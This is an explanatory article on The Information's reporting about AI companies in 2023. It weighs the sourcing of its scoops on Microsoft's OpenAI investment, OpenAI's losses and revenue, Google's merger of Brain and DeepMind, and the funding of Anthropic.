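# The Information's AI coverage in 2023

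## The Information and how it reported on AI in 2023

The Information is a subscription news site in San Francisco that covers the technology business. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, launched it on 4 December 2013, according to The Information's *The Big List*, and kept full ownership as it grew. In 2023 its reporters broke many of the stories about the companies building artificial intelligence: OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor; Google; and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Most of those articles rely on unnamed sources and sit behind a paywall. Because few people had read them, much of what the public learned that year about OpenAI's finances and internal quarrels came from other outlets' summaries.

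### What subscribers pay for

A year's subscription to The Information cost $399 in 2016, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) profile *Inside (The) Information* (2016). The price was still $399 in December 2023, when Roush (2023) quoted it from Vanity Fair in *How The Information has thrived in the past decade*. Subscribers in 2016 got two stories a day and no advertising. The Information continued to publish few stories by the standards of online news. For its tenth anniversary, it counted a little over 9,000, or about two and a half a day.

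Edmund Lee of The New York Times profiled Lessin in early 2020, in an article that The Lowdown Blog (2020) reposted. Lessin told Lee that the site had turned profitable in 2016 and expected $20 million in sales in 2020. Lee also reported that it had passed 20,000 subscribers around mid-2019, citing three people familiar with the business. Lessin would confirm only that the number was higher than 20,000.

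In *Inside The Information's paywall strategy*, Lessin told Owens that about half of the subscribers, or slightly fewer, worked in technology, and that the rest were business people who needed to follow the industry. Investors matter out of proportion to their numbers. In 2016 the site introduced a $10,000 subscription for hedge funds, venture capitalists and private equity managers, which included private monthly calls and briefings from the reporting team.

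Before the launch, Lessin asked six people in technology and finance what coverage they wanted, and decided to leave company announcements to other outlets. Digiday's *How Jessica Lessin used her reporting chops to build The Information* gives her rule as "no aggregation". The rule makes commercial sense because rewriting a press release that many sites will also rewrite doesn't sell subscriptions. Lessin told Owens that the articles themselves bring in new subscribers, especially scoops, and a former reporter, Reed Albergotti, recalled that one 2016 article about the head of Google's Nest division sold more than 600 subscriptions in a day. The Information's reporters look for what companies would rather keep private, such as revenue, valuations, unannounced products, resignations and fights between executives.

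The pattern shows up in the site's exclusives, the stories that an outlet publishes before anyone else. The Information lists twenty in a row from 5 to 19 July 2023. Four of them were about people leaving or losing their jobs, and most of the others were about money or strategy. Three concerned AI. The reporters' attributions varied a good deal:

| Date (July 2023) | Story | Attribution in the opening lines |
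|---|---|---|
| 6 | Google's custom phone chip is at least a year late | "two people with direct knowledge" |
| 11 | ByteDance plans to buy back employees' shares | An email to current and former employees |
| 12 | Liquid Death, a canned-water company, hires a bank for a share listing | "a person familiar with the matter" |
| 17 | SpaceX expects about $8 billion in revenue | "people familiar with the discussions" |
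| 17 | Amazon's chief economist left in March | The economist, by name |
| 18 | Cameo, a video app, lays off at least 80 people | Two former employees involved in the layoffs |

These are different grades of evidence. An email is a document that somebody could later produce. Reporters generally reserve "direct knowledge" for people who took part in something or saw the documents, while "familiar with the matter" can also cover someone who heard about it from a colleague.

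### The AI reporters

Amir Efrati, whom Lessin had hired from The Wall Street Journal, was the site's executive editor by the end of 2023 and still wrote AI stories. On 14 July he, Aaron Holmes and Anissa Gardizy reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was giving small cloud companies such as CoreWeave generous allotments of scarce AI chips. Kate Clark covered venture capital and wrote the newsletter Dealmaker. In July she and Erin Woo also reported on large companies competing with venture funds for AI start-ups. Jon Victor followed the race between OpenAI and Google, including the rush in September to release "multimodal" models, which handle images as well as text.

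Stephanie Palazzolo joined The Information from Business Insider, where she had also covered AI, according to her staff page. She wrote the newsletter AI Agenda, whose first edition The Information published on 24 July 2023 under the headline "Pressure Grows on OpenAI to Respond to Meta's Challenge". In it, she promised readers science "at the heart of our analysis" and the scoops on deals and people typical of The Information.

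AI coverage brought in subscribers. By The Information's count, six of the 100 articles that brought in the most subscriptions over its first ten years were about OpenAI. Google had the most, with twelve, while Apple had six and Microsoft had four.

### How an exclusive travels

On 3 January 2023, The Information reported that Microsoft was preparing a version of its search engine, Bing, that would use ChatGPT's technology to answer some queries. Microsoft announced such a version the next month. The reporters cited "two people with direct knowledge of the plans", according to the article's opening paragraph as quoted on the blog beSpacific.

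The news agency Reuters then put out a summary. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, ran it without mentioning Reuters. Slashdot's *Microsoft and OpenAI Working On ChatGPT-Powered Bing In Challenge To Google* has the same sentences but credits Reuters, so its readers got Reuters' summary of The Information's report of what two people had said. Reuters and Slashdot both kept the phrase "direct knowledge", but the next day SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft will add a ChatGPT-powered search feature to Bing* (2023) described the two people as "two sources familiar with the matter". The opening sentence of Axios' *Microsoft's Bing search has big ChatGPT plans* (2023) gave the source only as "per The Information".

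At least five other sites had the story that week, and those five all relied on the same two people. Someone who searched for the story and saw it on several sites might reasonably have thought it was well confirmed.

Lessin regards this spread as an answer to the charge that paywalls keep news from the public. When Scire (2021), in *The Information’s Jessica Lessin built a newsroom she wanted to work in*, asked whether reliable journalism was becoming available only to paying readers, Lessin replied that dozens of outlets pick up a big scoop and millions of people learn of it: "If the story is important enough, everyone will know about it." She is right about a story's main claim, but other outlets are less likely to repeat its qualifications, as the SiliconANGLE rewrite shows, or the supporting detail that would let a reader judge how firm the claim is.

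### What a reader can check

Without a subscription, a reader can see an article's headline, reporters' names, date and opening paragraphs, though Lessin told Owens that the site unlocks at least half of its stories for people who provide an email address. Sometimes the opening paragraphs are enough. In the SpaceX item, they include both the revenue figure and its attribution. On 12 July 2023, the site published "Sam Altman's Tangle of Investments", about OpenAI's chief executive. Non-subscribers could read that Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, but the preview breaks off at "But Altman, 38, has a...", before describing his investments.

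A subscriber can read the whole article and still not know who the two sources are, whether one got the information from the other, or what either stood to gain. Sources' motives are especially suspect in stories about a private company's finances, because forecasts like SpaceX's go to investors, and a person who has seen one may well own shares or be trying to buy or sell some. Even if the number is accurate, the source may have shared it with a reporter because it helped somebody.

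Readers are left with outside evidence to check The Information's reports. Another outlet's story adds evidence only if it cites its own sources rather than The Information. A company may confirm or deny a report, but a refusal to comment is weak evidence either way. The best check usually comes late, in a product launch, a securities filing, a court exhibit or testimony under oath.

The Information has sometimes given readers more evidence than it did in its AI stories. In June 2017 it reported that six women had accused the venture capitalist Justin Caldbeck of unwanted sexual advances, and three of them spoke on the record. Caldbeck resigned and his firm collapsed soon afterwards. Few people will put their names to a leak about their employer's revenue, though, so it would be unreasonable to expect named sources in the AI stories.

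### An award, and complaints of closeness

The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an association of business journalists, gave the site its 2023 breaking-news award in the small-newsroom division for covering OpenAI's firing of Altman that November. SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards* credits eight reporters: Woo, Gardizy, Holmes, Efrati, Victor, Palazzolo, Clark and Cory Weinberg. In a one-sentence comment in SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Honorees*, the judges called the stories "well-sourced" and said that they gave "good, real-time context for what was happening at the firm". The judges presumably knew no more than subscribers did about who the sources were, so the award is better evidence of speed and clarity than of accuracy.

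In a note on The Information's site, Lessin told her staff that they had come second only to The New York Times in total wins. SABEW's figures match her claim, with six wins for the Times and five for The Information. If honorable mentions are included, The Wall Street Journal was also ahead of The Information.

Critics have had more to say about Lessin's friendships. She has known Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, since they were students at Harvard. He was a groomsman at her 2012 wedding to Sam Lessin, whose start-up Facebook had bought, and he came to the site's launch party. In 2016, CJR reported complaints that she was too close to the people she covered and that her business required her to ask them for money. Lessin replied that she would lose subscribers if her coverage were soft, because they know the industry and would notice: "You earn respect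 by being tough, not writing puff pieces." Lee raised the issue again in 2020, crediting the site with some tough stories about Facebook but judging that it had so far taken only "smaller swipes" at the company. Lessin told him, "I'm very careful to draw lines around my personal life."

The complaint came up again in July 2025, when Lessin interviewed Zuckerberg for the first episode of the site's live video show. *The Information Gap* (Darcy, 2025) reported discontent among media insiders over their friendship. *The Information’s Lessin criticized for not disclosing Zuckerberg friendship* (Roush, 2025) quoted a New York Post report that Lessin had not mentioned the friendship in the interview and that the site had published the transcript without a disclosure. Amazon, a company the site covers, sponsored the show, as Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Interview Derailed After His Audio Doesn’t Work*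 noted.

None of this is directly about the 2023 stories on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but the broader objection applies to them because the site's readers, subjects and likely sources overlap. Ten of the eleven most highly valued technology companies subscribed in 2016, and Google was a corporate client in 2020. Lessin's reply is partly persuasive here, since a subscriber at Google can spot a mistake about Google, but it doesn't address the stories that nobody pursued.

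### OpenAI's board and the computing bill

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, which it promised to develop for everyone's benefit. Donations could not pay for that, so in 2019 it set up a "capped profit" company beneath the nonprofit that could take investors' money. Investors could collect profits only up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

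OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to the investors. Their concerns included AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2023 reporters also used "safety" to label one side of an argument inside OpenAI about how fast to release products.

That argument grew sharper after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The need for compute, the chips and data-centre time that AI models require, also grew. Training a model takes a great deal of compute before it brings in any revenue, and every answer afterwards adds to the cost, so a popular free chatbot is expensive to run.

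Reporters usually measured income as annualized revenue, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this figure is much higher than the revenue it actually took in over the year. Suppose a start-up takes in $10 million in January and its monthly revenue rises by $10 million every month, reaching $120 million in December. Its annualized revenue at the end of the year is $1.44 billion, but its total revenue for the year is $780 million.

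Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, had their own reason to pay for all this. Foley (2023) explained in *Could OpenAI's ChatGPT make Microsoft's long-rumored Bing chatbot a reality?* that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and that its cloud service, Azure, became OpenAI's exclusive provider. Part of such an investment comes back to the investor as sales. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up that then spends $600 million of it on the company's servers, the company books $600 million in sales and keeps its stake. It still has to pay for the servers and electricity, but its net outlay is much less than $1 billion, and some of its cloud growth comes from its own money. Discounts can serve the same purpose. Clark and Woo reported in July 2023 that Google and Nvidia were increasingly winning stakes in AI start-ups by offering founders price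 breaks on cloud computing or chips.

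## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the cost of computing

By the end of 2022, Microsoft had committed $3 billion to OpenAI. The Information's first AI stories of 2023 were about the products Microsoft hoped to get in return.

### Bing and Office

Aaron Holmes reported on 3 January that the version of Bing using ChatGPT's technology could launch before the end of March, a detail that Rappler repeated. Microsoft announced the new Bing in February, so Holmes's two sources were right about both the product and the timing. The timing is the better test of the sources, because anyone who knew that Microsoft owned a stake in OpenAI and a search engine far behind Google's could have guessed the product.

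Later that week The Information reported that Microsoft had "discussed" adding OpenAI's technology to Word, PowerPoint and Outlook so that customers could generate text from simple prompts. The opening paragraphs, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Looks To Add OpenAI's Chatbot Technology To Word, Email*, cite two people with direct knowledge. One described the plan, and the other said that Microsoft's engineers had spent more than a year applying OpenAI's models to customers' private data and were still developing ways to train the models on it without leaking it to other customers. Business Standard's *Microsoft may add OpenAI writing technology to Office, other apps* (2023) was less cautious by 8 January, and opened by saying that Microsoft "will reportedly add" the technology.

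Microsoft announced the product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 16 March. Company officials said it would inherit the security and management controls already in Microsoft 365, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses Microsoft's plans for business customers. The officials evidently expected customers to worry about their data, as The Information's second source had suggested.

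### Who reported the $10 billion first

On 20 October 2022, Holmes, Kate Clark, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI was in "advanced talks" to raise more money from Microsoft. They cited one person with knowledge of the discussions, and their opening paragraphs give no sum. The Wall Street Journal reported the talks on the same day, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) noted. The Information itself found that existing shareholders had sold OpenAI stock in 2021 at a price that valued the company at nearly $20 billion, which several people confirmed to the reporters.

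The $10 billion figure first appeared on 9 January 2023, in Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023). Semafor cited people familiar with the matter, mentioned documents sent to prospective investors, and credited The Information with the October report of talks. The next morning, Mathews and Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune's *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* that their own sources had also told them "up to $10 billion", and they credited Semafor with the figure. They could not establish whether Microsoft would pay entirely in cash or partly in services.

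On 23 January Microsoft confirmed a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" in OpenAI (quoted in Semafor) but gave no amount. That day a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the total was $10 billion over several years (Bass, 2023, *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*).

Evidence from a lawsuit later supported the $10 billion figure. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Microsoft, arguing that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. In its trial coverage, Quartz (2026) listed Microsoft's investments as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. GeekWire's coverage described an internal email from April 2022, when Microsoft was already preparing to invest the $10 billion. In it, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told colleagues that he did not want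 Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft was therefore working on the investment about six months before The Information and the Journal learned of the talks, and nine months before Semafor learned the amount.

### The terms

The leaked accounts of the terms don't quite match. Semafor's sources said that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Bloomberg's source said that Microsoft would get "nearly half" of OpenAI's financial returns until OpenAI had repaid the investment up to a cap. Of the first $1 billion in profit, Microsoft would collect $750 million by Semafor's account and a little under $500 million by Bloomberg's. Both sources may have been describing parts of the same deal, with a 75% share at first and then 49% until Microsoft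 reached the cap, though neither outlet said so.

The two January reports also differ on which deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion. Semafor wrote that it was Microsoft's investment, while Mathews and Kahn wrote that it was a separate deal in which venture capitalists would buy shares from employees and other insiders.

None of these reports gave the size of Microsoft's cap. Musk's lawyer disclosed a figure on 11 May 2026 while questioning Nadella about a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent to the board in January 2023. The memo gave a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. California Insider reported that this sum was called the "target redemption amount" in the contract and would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. Four increases of 20% would take $92 billion past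 $190 billion. The longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more it would have to pay to end Microsoft's claim.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) fairly called the $92 billion a goal, since Microsoft had no guarantee of collecting it. Nadella testified that the return could as easily have been zero. OpenAI and Microsoft removed the caps on Microsoft's returns when they restructured the deal in 2025.

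The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies to hand over information about their partnerships. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), FTC staff found that such deals gave the cloud companies equity and a share of revenue, and required the AI developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The staff warned that not every term applied to every partnership, and they anonymized confidential details, so their findings are good evidence of how these deals generally worked but weaker evidence about Microsoft's contract.

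Bass had similarly reported in January 2023 that much of the value of Microsoft's deal would take the form of computing on Azure, according to two people familiar with it. At the trial, witnesses described three ways Microsoft made money from OpenAI, which Piedmont Exedra (2026) listed as payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on its equity. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put the company's revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion. That is nearly three-quarters of the $13 billion, though it is revenue, not profit. Neither number includes the computing that Microsoft gave up. Nadella testified that the company couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams.

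### What OpenAI lost in 2022

On 4 May 2023, Woo and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI had lost around $540 million in 2022, roughly double its 2021 loss. They cited three people with knowledge of the company's finances and attributed the loss to the cost of training models and hiring key employees from Google. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI weighs raising more funding after losses doubled in 2022* (2023) mentioned an earlier report that OpenAI had recruited more than 50 machine-learning specialists from Google.

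Woo and Efrati also reported, citing Altman's associates, that he had privately suggested raising as much as $100 billion in the coming years to build an AGI capable of improving itself. This claim deserves less weight than the reported loss, because three people who have seen a company's accounts should all give the same number, while an account of a remark about future fundraising depends on the listeners' memory and on whether the speaker meant it.

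OpenAI's $540 million loss in 2022 is a poor measure of the cost of GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. Much of that cost probably fell in 2022, when OpenAI finished building the model. But the loss is OpenAI's total spending minus its revenue, and that spending included salaries, experiments, other models and servers for existing customers. The Information later put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million, which would make its total spending about $568 million.

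At an event at MIT in April 2023, Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If OpenAI spent all of that in 2022, it would be at least 18% of the year's spending, but the exact cost can't be worked out from the loss. OpenAI may also have paid less than the computing was worth, because Nadella testified that Microsoft had given it reduced prices early on.

### What it cost to run ChatGPT

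Dylan Patel, an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that running ChatGPT might cost as much as $700,000 a day. The Information cited the estimate, and SiliconANGLE repeated it in its summary of the May article. Over a year it comes to:

$700,000 × 365 = $255.5 million

That is a little under half of the 2022 loss and about nine times the 2022 revenue. It is also more than the $200 million in revenue that OpenAI expected for all of 2023, according to a forecast that Reuters reported.

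The calculation uses the top of Patel's estimate and assumes that the daily cost stays the same. But that cost depends on how many people use ChatGPT, how long their conversations are, which model answers them and what OpenAI pays for computing, all of which could change within months. Patel was also estimating from outside the company.

Subtracting the $255.5 million from the 2022 loss of $540 million also wouldn't show what OpenAI spent on everything else, because ChatGPT was open to the public for only the last 32 days of that year. Even at $700,000 a day, running it would have cost $22.4 million in 2022, or about 4% of the loss. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from other spending, and OpenAI incurred the chatbot's running costs mainly in 2023.

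According to Semafor, Altman had put the computing cost at a few cents each time someone used the chatbot. At three cents a chat, Patel's figure of $700,000 a day would pay for about 23 million chats. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users two months after its release, so this rough check makes Patel's figure believable.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper models

Most of this computing ran on Nvidia chips, which were expensive and in short supply. On 18 April, The Information reported that Microsoft had been developing its own AI chip, code-named Athena, since as early as 2019. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the project, one of whom said that a small group of Microsoft and OpenAI employees was already testing the chip, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Readies AI Chip as Machine Learning Costs Surge*. They were testing it on large language models such as GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE's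 *Microsoft reportedly developing its own AI chip named ‘Athena’* (2023).

Nvidia influenced which cloud companies grew, because it decided who got its chips. In the 14 July article on CoreWeave, Holmes, Anissa Gardizy and Efrati linked surging revenue at small cloud companies to Nvidia's help and to what The Information called "the complicated politics of the tech industry". Athena was probably part of those politics. Microsoft was a large Nvidia customer trying to become less dependent on it, while CoreWeave wasn't designing a replacement for Nvidia's chips.

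Gardizy returned to Microsoft's chip in October, reporting in The Information, on the word of one person with direct knowledge, that Microsoft would unveil it at a conference the following month. Microsoft did so, under the name Maia 100. On 15 November, Patel and Xie (2023) published an analysis of the chip, *Microsoft Infrastructure*, and wrote that Microsoft planned to spend more than $50 billion a year on data centres from 2024. The April and October stories were right about the chip's existence and its debut. The debut did not show whether the chip would save Microsoft much money, and The Information later reported that the chip effort had fallen behind.

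On 17 October, Jon Victor and Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI had begun work in late 2022 on a model code-named Arrakis, which would have made ChatGPT cheaper to run. They added that a success would have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce new models while the two companies were finishing their $10 billion deal. By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had dropped the launch because Arrakis ran less efficiently than it had expected, according to "people with knowledge of the situation".

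Outsiders had little to check this against, because OpenAI had never announced the model. *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune the next day, relied on The Information. According to The Decoder, The Information also reported that OpenAI's researchers had turned to a version of GPT-4 that would respond faster. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. That fits the report, but it doesn't confirm that the researchers gave up on Arrakis or why.

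Microsoft wasn't relying on OpenAI's models alone. A company spokesperson said in an update to Directions on Microsoft's article on Copilot that the product used models from both OpenAI and Microsoft. One model might be best for suggesting edits to a paragraph in Word, while another could handle formatting just as well and perhaps more quickly. On 16 November, The Information published a short item on another AI developer, headlined "Microsoft to Sell AI From Cohere as Business Moves Beyond OpenAI". The spokesperson's comment is better evidence than the Cohere deal that Microsoft was matching models to tasks, which is one way to save money. The deal shows that Microsoft wanted to offer its customers a wider range of models, and customers might have chosen Cohere's for reasons other than price.

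### Revenue

OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than its own forecasts. Efrati and Holmes reported in The Information in August that the company was on pace to take in more than $1 billion over the next 12 months, far ahead of what it had told shareholders to expect. Two further reports followed before the end of the year:

| Published in 2023 | Annualized revenue | Revenue per month | Attribution |
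|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | More than $1 billion | More than $80 million | One person with direct knowledge |
| 12 October | $1.3 billion | About $108 million | Altman, speaking to staff |
| 30 December | More than $1.6 billion | About $133 million | Two people with knowledge of the figure |

The October figure is the best supported of the three. Benzinga's *OpenAI's Revenue Crossed $1.3B Annualized Rate, CEO Tells Staff* (2023) summarized the report on the day it came out. Altman had given the figure to employees, many of whom could have contradicted The Information if it had misquoted him. However, he had a reason to present the business well, and the figure he gave them was not an audited account. The December report by Maria Heeter, Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo in The Information came after the November leadership crisis, and the reporters read the growth as a sign that OpenAI had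 kept its customers.

*OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, later reported another figure that Altman had given to staff. It continues the same trend, but it comes from the same news site, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier numbers. Mathews and Kahn at Fortune, who had separate sources, put 2022 revenue at about $35 million, against The Information's $28 million. The gap is large in percentage terms, but both figures are very small compared with the loss.

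The figures in the table are annualized, so none of them is OpenAI's revenue for 2023. The August figure is especially easy to misread next to the $540 million loss, as it appeared in Taylor's Fortune article (2023). The loss was for 2022, before OpenAI charged for ChatGPT, while the $1 billion was an annualized pace reached in the summer of 2023. It is fairer to compare August's revenue with Patel's estimate of running costs, which comes to about $21 million a month, or roughly a quarter of that revenue. The real running cost was probably different by then, and OpenAI still had to pay for training and salaries.

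The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI was therefore losing about as much every five days as it had in all of 2022. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That was roughly 30 times the figure at the end of 2023.

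## Google's merged AI laboratory and the funding of Anthropic

Google had two large, rival AI laboratories when ChatGPT came out. Google Brain, in California, had developed the transformer, the design behind both ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard. DeepMind, in London, was better known for research without an immediate product, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded it, and let it run almost independently.

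DeepMind's managers wanted more independence and proposed a partial spinout or a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

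### The Gemini article

Bard's poor start led Google's two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, to work together. A faulty demonstration cut Google's market value by $100 billion in a day, according to Thurrott (2023), and when Google opened the chatbot to a limited public on 21 March 2023, it compared poorly with ChatGPT. In "Alphabet's Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI", published in The Information on 29 March, Jon Victor and Amir Efrati reported that engineers from both laboratories were building a model called Gemini. Business Standard quoted a passage saying the work had begun "in recent weeks".

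Other outlets repeated more details from the article. The Decoder's *Gemini* reported that the model would have a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that Google would train it on tens of thousands of its own AI chips, called TPUs. Jeff Dean, who ran Brain and was Google's most senior AI researcher, was writing code for it himself. 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies* also reported that Gemini would have a trillion parameters, like OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so this comparison was between a leaked plan and an unconfirmed number. Google later confirmed that it had trained Gemini on TPUs, but didn't disclose how many parameters the largest version had.

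According to the article, each laboratory had wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, but two separate projects would have required an enormous amount of compute twice over. A person familiar with the situation said that they had "little choice but to work together". Ynetnews' *AI wars* added that the laboratories' disagreements had mostly been about ethical oversight. That would fit the failed talks of 2021, though The Decoder's summary doesn't include it.

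A week later Martin Peers, who writes a daily column for The Information, argued that the rivalry had probably slowed Alphabet's progress in AI. He contrasted Alphabet with OpenAI, where researchers and engineers worked together. The rivalry plausibly explains why Google was late, but the comparison leaves out Google's other reasons for caution, including the risk that a chatbot might damage its search business.

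### Jacob Devlin and the ChatGPT data

The most widely repeated part of the article was about Jacob Devlin, a prominent Google researcher. Devlin had resigned and joined OpenAI after warning Dean, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and other managers that the Bard team was training its model on ChatGPT's answers. According to the passage that 9to5Google quoted, he believed the team "appeared to be relying heavily" on ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. He also worried that Bard would sound like ChatGPT. Other employees thought the practice broke OpenAI's terms of service, which barred anyone from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.

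News Central TV's *Google Accused by Ex-Employee of Stealing OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Bard* cites one person with firsthand knowledge and another who had been briefed. This sourcing is reasonable support for the claim that Devlin gave the warning, but weaker support for the claim that he was right, since he described only what he believed the team appeared to be doing. The headline omits that caution and presents his warning as an accusation of "stealing".

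Google's spokesman, Chris Pappas, told The Verge, "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." When The Verge asked whether Google had ever used such data, Pappas said he could only share the earlier statement, BGR reported. His denial therefore covered only the present. According to Thurrott, a source told Victor and Efrati that Google had stopped using the data, so both accounts could be true. Google also had some time to retrain the model between Devlin's departure in January and the public's first use of Bard in March.

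Victor and Efrati later reported in The Information that Devlin had returned to his old job at Google, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. They took this as a sign of how fierce the competition for researchers had become. His return doesn't show what was in Bard's training data, and no public document has shown it either.

### The merger of 20 April

Twenty-two days after the Gemini article, Google announced that it would merge Brain and DeepMind into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that Dean would become Google's chief scientist, report to Pichai and lead the most important technical projects, starting with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". James Manyika, a senior vice president, took over the rest of Google Research.

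Pichai justified the merger by saying that one team backed by Google's computing would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) said that the work needed faster execution and simpler decision-making. Neither mentioned OpenAI or the cost of training two large models, which had been the explanation in The Information. The two accounts are compatible, but the one from Victor and Efrati's source was more concrete.

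Pichai described Dean's new post as an "elevated role", but the official announcement was vague about what would happen to his management duties. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

Victor and Efrati had reported the joint model and Dean's hands-on part in it, but outlets that summarized their article did not mention a merger or Hassabis taking charge of Brain's researchers. The headline, about pausing grudges, also suggests temporary cooperation rather than a merger. The Decoder had noted that nobody knew whether Gemini would be multimodal, a question Pichai's note answered. A public hint of the merger came in February, when Alphabet said that it would stop reporting DeepMind under "Other Bets", its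 group of long-range ventures, and include it in corporate costs instead. Hassabis also wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating "over recent months", so the planning had probably started before the article appeared.

### Gemini's delay and launch

On 16 November, The Information reported that Google had delayed Gemini's release to cloud customers. In its summary line, the site called the delay badly timed because Google's cloud sales were growing more slowly while Microsoft's growth had picked up. Google had told some customers to expect the model in November and was now telling them to wait until the first quarter of 2024. At the start of December, the site reported that Google had also postponed the launch itself to January.

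Google launched Gemini on 6 December. It put a mid-sized version, Gemini Pro, into Bard that day and offered it to cloud customers a week later. Gemini Ultra, the largest version and the one meant to compete with GPT-4, came out in February 2024. The November report was right that customers would not get Gemini that month, but its first-quarter date was right only for Ultra. The January date was wrong for the launch as a whole. Google may have changed its plans after the reporters' sources spoke.

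Two months later Gemini embarrassed Google by producing offensive and historically absurd answers. Victor opened a 2024 article in The Information, "Google's Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push", with a staff meeting in early March. Hassabis told DeepMind's employees that they were responsible for the underlying technology, but that others at Google were in charge of getting it to users. Victor's source heard the remark, as did many colleagues, so the evidence for it is good. The article's subheading claims that the one thing Hassabis lacked and most wanted was control. That is an interpretation, and he could equally have been explaining who was at fault.

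Google centralized further in April 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that it would move more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind. That gave Hassabis a larger organization and tied it more closely to Google's products. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis handed over daily operations and became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, runs the unit as a senior vice president under Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Dean left to start a company, Discovery Loop, in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

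Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three DeepMind engineers told Fortune the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its leadership and research autonomy. At The Information, Peers was unimpressed by the news and wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had really been running DeepMind day to day. One of the engineers in Nolan's article said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. These accounts make Victor's 2024 reading more believable, though they concern a later period.

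### Anthropic's investors

While Google was merging its laboratories, it was also funding a competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over how to develop AI safely. Amodei has since denied the common story that they left because of Microsoft's first investment. Anthropic argues that researchers need powerful models to study in order to learn how to make them safe, and that a company at the front of the field can influence how others behave. Staying at the front takes a lot of compute, and therefore a lot of outside money. Anthropic's biggest early backer was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, which invested about $500 million in 2022 and went bankrupt that November.

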